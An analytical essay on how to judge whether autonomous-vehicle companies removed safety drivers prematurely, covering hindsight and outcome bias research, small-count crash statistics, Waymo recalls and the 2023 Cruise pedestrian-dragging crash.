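A review of a safety-driver removal has to decide whether keeping the driver was worth the cost, much as a court in a negligence case decides whether a skipped precaution was worth taking. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave such a case to 76 Stanford students, who watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony about a city's new drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and make the river flood unless an operator was there to raise it. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million in damage, so the instructions said that hiring the operator was justified if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

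Some of the students acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator, and 24 percent (6 of 25) wanted to. The others acted as jurors, who heard the same testimony but also learned that the city had not hired anyone and that a flood had followed in the bridge's first winter. Although they had to judge by what the city knew when it decided, 57 percent (29 of 51) held it responsible. The judge also warned about half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference, with 56 percent of these jurors holding the city responsible, compared with 58 percent of the rest.

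The two settings differed in more than whether the flood had happened. A trial encourages people to assign blame, which a planning meeting does not, and the jurors heard nothing about the burden of proof. Kamin and Rachlinski also acknowledge that some students may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability above or below 10 percent to match it. The same could happen in reviews of removals. If a company's acceptance criterion is a number, a reviewer who already blames the company can choose an estimate just above it.

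### Rating a decision when the odds are known

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether outcomes affect how people judge decisions even when they are told the odds. They asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a heart bypass for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings were 0.7 points higher when the outcome was a success.

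Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023), and outcomes again affected the ratings. A more serious worry is that the students may have suspected that the physician knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can have inside knowledge. In one, a man turns down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

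Knowing that outcomes should not count does little to stop people from being influenced by them. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the medical experiment whether they should have taken the outcomes into account. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

Suppose two panels review a company's decision to remove its safety drivers, and both receive the company's complete file from the day of the removal. Only one panel learns that a car seriously injured a cyclist four months later. Based on the file, each panel estimates how likely such a crash was within a year, then scores the decision from 0 to 10. The uninformed panel estimates 6 percent and gives a 7. The informed panel estimates 12 percent and gives a 4. The organizer then asks both panels to assume that 6 percent is correct and score the decision again. The uninformed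 panel stays at 7, and the informed panel moves up to 5.5.

In this invented example, the informed panel's higher estimate of the risk lowered the company's score by 1.5 points, and hindsight bias could explain that part. The remaining gap of 1.5 points is outcome bias, because both panels now use the same probability and have read the same file. The two biases need different remedies. Agreeing on a probability does not remove outcome bias. A rule chosen in advance, such as accepting any removal with a risk below 8 percent, prevents outcome bias but does not correct an inflated estimate.

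### How much a crash should change the estimate

The informed panel may have been right to raise its estimate somewhat. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that it is often rational to think an event was more foreseeable after learning that it happened, partly because reviewers rarely have all the evidence that the decision makers had. For example, a long-time railroad employee notices things that never get into a court's briefing papers. Evidence usually points toward the truth, so a derailment is a sign that some of this unseen evidence pointed to one.

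Hedden's other reason applies even to a reviewer who has the whole file, because it may be unclear what conclusion the file supports. He imagines someone analyzing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version gives a 99.9 percent chance of cancer after exposure, and the other gives 0.1 percent. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the first version was probably correct.

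Baron and Hershey partly accept this, writing that an outcome is fair evidence when the decision maker knew much that the judge does not, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. An outsider who cannot see a robotaxi company's file can therefore reasonably infer more from a crash than an engineer who has read it all.

We can calculate how large the justified increase is. Suppose a reviewer has the complete file and is torn equally between two readings of it, one that implies a 2 percent chance of a serious crash within a year and one that implies 10 percent. Her estimate is 6 percent. A crash is five times as likely on the second reading, so after a crash she should give that reading a weight of five-sixths, which raises her estimate to 8.7 percent. In general, if m is her estimate before she learns of the crash and v is the variance that expresses her uncertainty about what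 the file supports, her estimate afterward should be:

m + v/m

With a mean m of 0.06 and a variance v of 0.0016, the updated estimate is 0.087. A reviewer who is certain what the file supports has a v of zero and should not change her estimate. The informed panel's 12 percent would be justified only if the standard deviation were 6 percentage points, as large as the original estimate.

The formula also suggests that some of Kamin and Rachlinski's jurors may have been reasonable. A juror who thought the testimony supported a flood risk of 8 percent, with a standard deviation of 4 points, could properly raise that estimate to the 10 percent threshold after learning of the flood. The experiment did not measure how unsure the jurors were, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 24 and 57 percent was error.

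Apart from these two sources of uncertainty, a crash is no evidence about what the company could have foreseen. Reviewers who have already used Bayes' rule to raise the chance that a removal was premature would count the crash twice if they also treated it as a further reason because it now seems foreseeable. Hedden calls his defense of hindsight partial, since people can revise their estimates by more than the evidence warrants or revise them to protect their self-esteem.

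### Quiet months and near misses

Good outcomes should change estimates too, but usually by very little. If the year passes without a serious crash, the reviewer who was torn between 2 and 10 percent should lower her estimate only from 6 to 5.8 percent. Yet people often treat such a year as proof that the removal was sound.

People can also misjudge a decision by its outcome when only luck prevented a crash. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organizations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane and a truck swerves around it in time. The robotaxi's mistake is the same as if the truck had hit it, but a log of collisions would not include it. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether Tesla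 considers a near miss notable.

How people see a near miss affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, study why some near misses lead to complacency and others to action. People who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimate later dangers and make riskier decisions, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened makes people more careful.

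*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, shows how an organization can get used to a danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. Those shuttles came back safely, and after each analysis engineers and managers accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She concluded that the people involved were mostly following the rules, and that warnings which looked obvious after the disaster had been weak or mixed at the time.

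On her account, if a company's staff all thought sudden braking was acceptable, a reviewer should not assume they knew it was dangerous and hid it. But their agreement does not justify removing the safety drivers. The reviewer has to find out when the company began to accept the braking, and whether it had new evidence that the braking was harmless or had merely gone some months without a crash.

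### How to review a past removal

Reviewers can be biased by hindsight even when they try to be fair, so a review should rely on procedure. Kamin and Rachlinski report that earlier researchers had urged people to try harder, rewarded them for unbiased answers and warned them about hindsight, all without success. Some had reduced the bias, though not eliminated it, by changing the task, for example by having people explain how things could have turned out differently.

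Reviewers should first establish what the removal covered and on what day the company decided on it. They should then judge the decision by documents from that day or earlier, including the safety case. Interviews are less reliable because people can misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events during the trips. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher estimates than they had given for events they believed had happened. Similarly, an engineer who sincerely remembers predicting a crash may have had only a mild doubt.

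Next, the reviewers compare the evidence with the criteria the company wrote down beforehand. If the criteria were vague or lax, the reviewers should write down their own standard before they read the evidence. They should also check whether the company changed any criteria shortly before the removal and, if so, why.

Knowing an outcome changes which facts seem important, including earlier warnings. Fischhoff had students rate the relevance of facts about the Gurka war on a seven-point scale. Students who read that the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after "sharp reverses", while those who read no ending gave it 4.3. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear". Reviewers should therefore collect all the warnings that were unresolved on the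 day of the removal and judge how serious the one that came true looked among them.

Suppose the company had 200 open warnings of similar severity, and past experience suggested that each had a 1 percent chance of leading to a serious crash within a year. If the warnings were independent, the chance that at least one would lead to a serious crash that year was 87 percent. Removing the drivers may have been unsound because the company could have foreseen that a serious crash was likely, even though it would be unfair to blame the engineers for not predicting which warning would lead to one.

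Where possible, the reviewers should not know the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the harm, but jurors would still guess that an accident had happened. A regulator could avoid this by giving reviewers the files of ten removals, some reversed and some not, without names or dates. The files would also include removals that went smoothly, which people rarely investigate. Experts would recognize a famous case, so the reviewers might have to come from another field, such as aviation.

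Hedden objects that hiding the outcome from jurors may deprive them of real evidence. Reviewers can address this by judging the decision before they know the outcome, then explaining what they learned from it about the file. A large, unexplained change in their judgment is probably due to bias. A better approach would be for an outside panel to rate the evidence on the day of the removal and seal its rating, so that nobody would have to reconstruct what was known years later.

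Even a careful review depends on internal documents, such as the part of Cruise's record that investigators published after its 2023 crash. Reviewers cannot recover doubts that staff never wrote down, and a company that expects a review may put less in writing. The documents may show that the company skipped a test, but not what the test would have found, and a reviewer who knows about the crash will tend to assume that it would have caught the fault.

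## What a few crashes and a few reversals can show

Outsiders who can't see a company's documents can still count its crashes, its miles and the times it put safety drivers back. Most of these counts are small, and what they can show depends on what the company claimed. One crash is weak evidence about a claimed rate, such as serious injuries per million miles, but one failure can disprove a claimed capability, such as handling a closed freeway lane.

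### How much a small count varies by chance

Statisticians usually model rare crashes as a Poisson process, which assumes that crashes happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate per mile. If the true rate is r crashes per million miles, the chance of exactly k crashes in n million miles is:

P(k) = (rn)^k × e^(−rn) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). Suppose r is 0.2 and the cars drive 5 million miles, so we expect one crash. The chance of no crash is 37 percent, of exactly one also 37 percent, and of two or more 26 percent. If two companies had equally safe cars, one could easily report no crashes while the other reported two.

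With no crashes, the formula reduces to e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. A rate above about 3/n would produce at least one crash in n miles more than 95 percent of the time. So after n miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns, a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked.

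Suppose a company's cars have had one crash with a serious injury in 5 million driverless miles. The simplest estimate of the rate is 0.2 per million miles, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.005 to 1.1, so its upper end is about 220 times its lower end. At the upper end, we would expect 5.57 such crashes in 5 million miles, and there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of one or none. At the lower end, we would expect 0.025, and there would be only a 2.5 percent chance of one or more.

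Statisticians call this an exact interval because it uses the Poisson formula directly. The usual shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.19 to 0.59 here, but a crash rate can't be negative. The shortcut works only for counts of about 30 or more, and few companies have had that many serious crashes.

Waymo publishes a human benchmark of 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, covering the areas where its cars drive but excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have about one such crash in 5 million miles, so the invented company has matched them. But the interval runs from one-fortieth of the benchmark rate to five times that rate. The benchmark also varies by city, from 0.10 in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. One crash in 5 million miles is twice the human rate in Phoenix and half the human rate in San Francisco, and the interval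 includes both cities' benchmarks.

The crash and the low total therefore do not establish whether the removal was premature in terms of risk. To show that its serious-crash rate is below the benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, the company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or about 23 million with one. Tesla's claim of 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" is even weaker evidence. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would cover that distance without a serious-injury crash 92 percent of the time, and by the rule of three, the claim is consistent with a true rate of up to 7.9 notable incidents per million miles.

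### The miles needed to prove a rate

The best-known argument about mileage comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers, who killed 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. At the time, the Google project that became Waymo had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles.

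The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million. If the cars' death rate were like that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that they were safer. The 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive that far.

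Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Self-driving cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they cause no more reported injuries than people do. But Paddock told the press that even 10 million miles would not allow conclusions about safety, according to Fortune (2016). That is true of deaths, and of injuries if the cars are only slightly safer than people.

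Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would also need simulation, pilot studies and other methods. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with those methods when the cars reached the public.

Today's fleets are much larger. Waymo reported 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its city totals through March add up to 220.6 million, so it drove about 51 million miles in one quarter. At that pace, it would drive RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months and 8.8 billion in more than 40 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant accepts RAND's arithmetic but asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. He calculates that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

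The distance needed is also shorter if the cars are much safer than people. RAND's figure of 11 billion miles is for a 20 percent improvement. For an 80 percent improvement, about 580 million miles would be enough by the same standard. Waymo reports a 95 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes, but it does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small.

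RAND's argument is thus much weaker for the largest fleet, but nearly as strong as before for a company about to remove its first safety drivers. That company has only supervised miles, in which the driver prevents some of the crashes the test is supposed to count. Critics therefore can't call a removal premature on the evidence merely because the company lacked statistical proof of a low death rate, since no company could have had that proof at that stage. They have to ask whether the simulations, the record of takeovers and the rest of the safety case were good enough.

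Later miles also prove less about the present system than their total suggests. RAND's calculation assumes one unchanging system, but Waymo's miles come from many software releases, which Waymo pools because splitting them would reduce the comparison's statistical power. The total is good evidence about the average of those releases but weaker evidence about the latest one. It also can't show that another company's system is safe. Tesla's 2.1 million driverless miles in Austin are less than 1 percent of the 275 million.

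### How growth uncovers old faults

The Poisson formula also gives the chance that a fault will show itself at least once:

P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−rate × miles)

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. The table applies the formula to three faults of different rarity, assuming the system and the roads stay the same.

| Miles driven | Fault that appears once per 5 million miles | Once per 50 million miles | Once per 500 million miles |
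|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 million | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 million | Nearly 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 200 million | Nearly 100% | 98% | 33% |

The middle column is realistic for a serious fault. Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in which its car dragged a pedestrian could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company with such a fault could have a 90 percent chance of driving 5 million miles without seeing it. If the company went on to drive 200 million miles, it would almost certainly see the fault and might put its drivers back. Critics would look for what had gone wrong with the system that year, although only the mileage had changed.

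Whether the removal was premature depends on what the fault does. A fault that occurs once per 50 million miles and kills someone each time adds two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. In that case, judged by risk, the removal was premature from the first day, even though a 5-million-mile test would have had a 90% chance of missing the fault. If the fault only makes the car block a lane for a few minutes, the cars could have been acceptably safe all along.

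This calculation can help reviewers who suspect that hindsight has made a fault look easy to find. Suppose a fault appears once in 200 million miles. The exact interval for its rate runs up to 5.57 per 200 million miles, and even at that upper limit, an earlier test of 5 million miles would have had only a 13 percent chance of revealing it. Reviewers could still blame the company if the fault appears mainly in a situation the company could have staged on a test track instead of waiting for it to come up by chance.

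According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), developers commonly put a new type of vehicle on the road in small numbers and add more only if no surprises occur. They do this to try to limit the harm from undiscovered faults. The same fault comes up less often when the cars drive fewer miles, which gives developers time to respond.

Regulators also use mileage to infer unreported events from a known one. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the agency, after discussions with Waymo, noted that the company's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and judged the likelihood of similar earlier incidents to be high. This inference is reasonable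 because bystanders film only a small share of what cars do, so one filmed incident probably means there were others. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents.

### When one failure is enough

Nobody had been injured in the school-bus incidents, so they did not raise Waymo's injury rate. They mattered because the company needs its cars to stop for school buses, and some did not. A single event can be enough to disprove a claim that the cars stop when they should. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions an earlier recall after one robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

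We can learn so much from one failure because every car in the fleet runs the same software, or one of a few versions of it. If a robotaxi drives into a closed lane because of its software, any other car with that software will probably do the same in the same conditions, whereas a human driver's mistake of this kind teaches us almost nothing about other drivers. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because of 13 trips into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that NHTSA believed all of the recalled cars had the defect. Waymo identified the cars to recall by their software and driverless capabilities, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

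A single failure disproves only the claim that the system always handles a situation. Few companies would claim that, and people make mistakes in construction zones too. A more sensible claim is that the system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 closed lanes. To test that, a company has to count the closed lanes its cars met, since miles are a poor substitute when closures are rare and unevenly spread. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 closures without a failure to support the claim. One failure in 10,000 closures would be consistent with it, but one in 50 would count strongly against it.

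Reviewers also have to rule out a cause particular to one car, such as a dirty sensor, and confirm that the removal covered the situation. If it did, and the software had the fault from the start, the company was wrong to believe that its system could handle the situation. The removal could still have been sound if failures were rare and mild enough, or if the company's safety case already allowed for them.

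When a company updates its software to fix a problem, it makes a new claim about what its cars can do, and that claim can also be wrong. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to make its cars stop for school buses. A year later NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The later violations count more heavily against Waymo than the first ones, because by then it knew exactly what to test.

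Waymo's cars may injure far fewer people than human drivers do even if the company was wrong to think they were ready for freeways. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind its November 2026 recall. Its published comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets, so freeway events could not have changed the result.

### Several cars in the same closure

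The 13 construction-zone entries happened on three dates. The Washington Times (2026) reports one in the Phoenix area on April 11, five there on April 19 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, and these probably were not. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they approach the same cones on the same night, so later entries on the same date add little information about the rate.

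If we treat the 13 entries as independent, the 95 percent interval for the expected number over the same amount of driving is 6.9 to 22.2. If we treat each of the three dates as one event, the interval is 0.6 to 8.8 dates, or about 3 to 38 entries at the average of 4.3 per date. The true uncertainty is greater still, because the number of cars involved also varies from date to date. But three events may be an undercount, since the five entries on April 19 could have involved more than one closure.

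Clusters also make quiet periods less reassuring. If failures come in groups of four, n miles without a failure put an upper bound of 3/n on the rate of groups, but 12/n on the rate of failures. A company whose cars meet few road closures in winter could therefore have a long clean record and then several failures in one spring night.

Accounts can differ on what counts as one event. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the California DMV described three Waymos driving into a construction zone on November 5 as a single incident. Engadget reports that three robotaxis entered construction zones on separate occasions. The November recall filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Anyone calculating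 incidents per mile should first decide whether to count cars, closures or nights.

A cluster of failures is stronger evidence about a system's capability than a single failure. One car in a closed lane may have had a faulty sensor, but if seven are found in one on the same day, the failures almost certainly share a cause. A cluster can therefore show that the system has a fault even when we are very unsure how often it occurs.

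### Counting the reversals

Reversals are rarer than crashes, and people can disagree about how to count them. California suspended the driverless permits of Pony.ai in 2021 and Cruise in 2023. Waymo reportedly put drivers back in 2018 and withdrew from freeways twice in 2026, in the spring and in November. Aurora moved its observers to the driver's seat in 2025, and Tesla may have returned some monitors in January 2026. That makes seven cases from five companies. But Tesla never confirmed the change, Aurora says its observers did not act as safety drivers, and Waymo withdrew from freeways both times over the same kind of failure. A stricter count would leave three or four.

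Numbers this small can't support a ranking of companies. Suppose one company has reversed two of its four removals and another has reversed none of its three. If all seven removals were equally likely to be reversed, chance alone would give both reversals to the first company 29 percent of the time. The second company's record would fit a true reversal rate as high as 63 percent. Removals also differ in size. One may cover a quiet suburb and another a whole metropolitan area with its freeways.

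The companies we can count are not a random sample either. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 without having removed its safety drivers from public roads, so it had no removal to reverse. Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, began driverless tests in Miami and Austin in May 2022 and closed that October. A fault could have forced a reversal only during those five months, while Waymo has had about nine years. A program that closes early can therefore have a cleaner record than one that lasts. If the weakest programs close before they remove their drivers, the remaining removals will also make the industry's judgment look better than it was.

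*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) puts Waymo's share of US autonomous miles at about 49 percent as of May 2025, and its share of the crash reports filed with NHTSA at 68 percent. These shares would suggest that Waymo crashes about twice as often per mile as the other companies combined, but the mileage and the reports may cover different periods, the companies drive on different roads, and many of the reports describe trivial contacts.

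Even a crash count large enough to rule out chance can mislead. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* repeats Electrek's estimate that Tesla's Austin robotaxis crashed once per 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The estimate rests on 14 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles. The exact interval is one crash per 34,000 to 105,000 miles, so even at the most favorable end, the robotaxis crashed about twice as often as the human figure. But the 14 include a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla, and a car that backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph. People seldom report such contacts. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that 60 percent of human crashes with only property damage never reach the police. The interval accounts for chance, but not for comparing different kinds of crash.

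There have been too few reversals for their number to show whether Waymo's decisions to remove safety drivers were sounder than Cruise's, whether the industry's decisions have improved since 2018, or whether reversals ordered by a regulator point to a premature removal more often than voluntary ones. We can learn much more from the details of a single case, such as which fault appeared and whether the company knew about it.

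The record also cannot provide the figures needed for Bayes' rule. The earlier calculation assumed that reversals follow 60 percent of premature removals and 15 percent of sound ones. Estimating the first rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 premature removals. Showing only that reversals are more common after premature removals would take roughly 15 removals of each kind, if the assumed figures were right. Someone would also have to identify the premature removals without using the reversals as evidence.

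## Cruise: what the internal record says about readiness

Outsiders know more about Cruise's reversal than about any other. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company published two investigations that drew on its own messages and vehicle data, and reporters obtained other internal documents. Most of this material deals with the crash and what Cruise told officials afterward. Only a small part concerns whether the company was ready to remove its safety drivers, and nearly all of that dates from after it first removed them.

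### Two years without safety drivers

California permitted Cruise to test without safety drivers in October 2020. Cruise opened a driverless ride-hailing service in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services. In a letter to the commission requesting permission to expand further, Cruise (2022) wrote that free night rides for staff and selected members of the public had covered nearly 70 percent of the city since late August 2022 and nearly all of it since early November.

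By December 16, 2022, the date of that letter, Cruise's cars had driven nearly five million miles, but only a little over 600,000 of them without a safety driver. Quinn Emanuel gives a total of over five million miles at the time of the crash. That figure probably counts only driverless miles, since Cruise's cars had already driven more than four million supervised miles by December 2022. If so, Cruise's driverless mileage grew about eightfold in less than ten months.

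On August 10, 2023, the commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. The safety engineer Philip Koopman writes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the hearings had been particularly contentious because Cruise's cars had blocked traffic and hindered emergency crews. A week after the approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger, and another Cruise car was in a collision elsewhere in the city the same night. The next day the DMV asked the company to halve its driverless fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The department clearly had doubts about Cruise six weeks before the crash that ended the service, but its request was not a reversal, since driverless service continued in the same places and at the same hours.

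### The crash of October 2, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. a Cruise car with nobody inside was waiting at a red light downtown, next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both drove toward the crosswalk across the intersection. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian. They come from a reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, and from Koopman's reading of it.

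| Seconds | What happened | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman steps into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in front of the Nissan | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
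| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again and drags her about 20 feet | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Firefighters had to lift the Cruise car to free the woman, and Cruise later paid her more than $8 million, according to a news report that Koopman (2024) cites in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*.

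Exponent traced the dragging to the software misjudging which side of the car had hit the woman. After a collision, Cruise's software inferred the side from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's own body hid her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance, except for one raised leg that pointed toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane. If the software had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

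The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop. A correct map might have prevented the dragging even though the software had misjudged the impact. The car stopped after 20 feet only because the woman's body was holding back a wheel and the software classified the resulting mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction. The maneuver could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

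Exponent found no broken part and no software fault in the narrow sense. Koopman calls such failures functional insufficiencies, meaning that the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Testing for bugs might not have found the problem.

Exponent and Koopman disagree more about the first impact. Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, because people need at least 1.1 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. It also calculated that the Cruise car would have missed her if its software had commanded braking the moment she landed. Koopman correctly concludes that the collision was not physically inevitable, but to avoid it the software would have had to recognize her and decide to brake with no delay.

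Koopman's better argument is that the car had earlier warning. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would cross the car's own path. If the car had braked when the Nissan struck her, it would have had about two seconds to spare. Exponent writes that even a reaction at that point might not have prevented the car from hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own braking calculation. Koopman also objects that the car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of its way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

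Nobody defends the car's second movement. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A safety driver might have made no difference to the first impact but would probably have cut the dragging short, since the car was moving for about seven seconds. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona could not have done the same, because the car moved off a twentieth of a second after it stopped and was already pulling over when they connected. Koopman argues that a car that has just lost track of a person struck a few feet away should not move until a remote assistant has approved it.

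### Why California suspended the permits

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits on October 24, effective immediately. It gave two grounds for suspending each one. Quinn Emanuel quotes the two for the testing permit, and the DMV listed all four in its public announcement.

| Permit | Ground concerning the cars | Ground concerning Cruise's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | Public safety required an immediate suspension, since the crash raised concerns that the test cars also could not respond safely to incidents involving a pedestrian | By failing to disclose the pullover on October 3, Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public |
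| Deployment | The cars' performance showed that they were not safe for the public's operation | Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology |

The DMV might well have suspended Cruise's permits even if the company had described the dragging at once. In a message on the day of the suspension, Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, wrote that the DMV's main concern was that the car had not distinguished a person from another object underneath it, and he ranked the company's silence second. Quinn Emanuel, however, called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, which suggests that Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been franker.

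Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers. On October 26 it voluntarily stopped driverless operations in its other cities too. Doubts about how the cars behaved contributed to the reversal, so the reversal is some evidence that the cars were less safe than Cruise had believed. Cruise returned to the roads with safety drivers in several cities in 2024, and General Motors closed the robotaxi program that December.

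### What the reviews examined

None of the published reviews examined whether Cruise had enough evidence when it removed its safety drivers. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel to establish what the company had told officials about the crash. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. They found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met NHTSA and the DMV on October 3. At those meetings, Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the dragging and waited for questions. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody told them what it showed.

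The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

The lawyers said almost nothing about readiness, and acknowledged this, leaving the safety of the cars and of Cruise's operations to engineers. A few of their findings do bear on whether the company could manage without staff in its cars. At least one employee told them that the team had dropped its playbook for severe incidents because it was "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined a virtual war room that nobody properly led. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had traveled, but his account did not reach the company's leaders in time to shape their response.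 Cruise did not interview the remote assistants until more than a week later, although with no one in the driver's seat they were the people best placed to tell the company what had happened.

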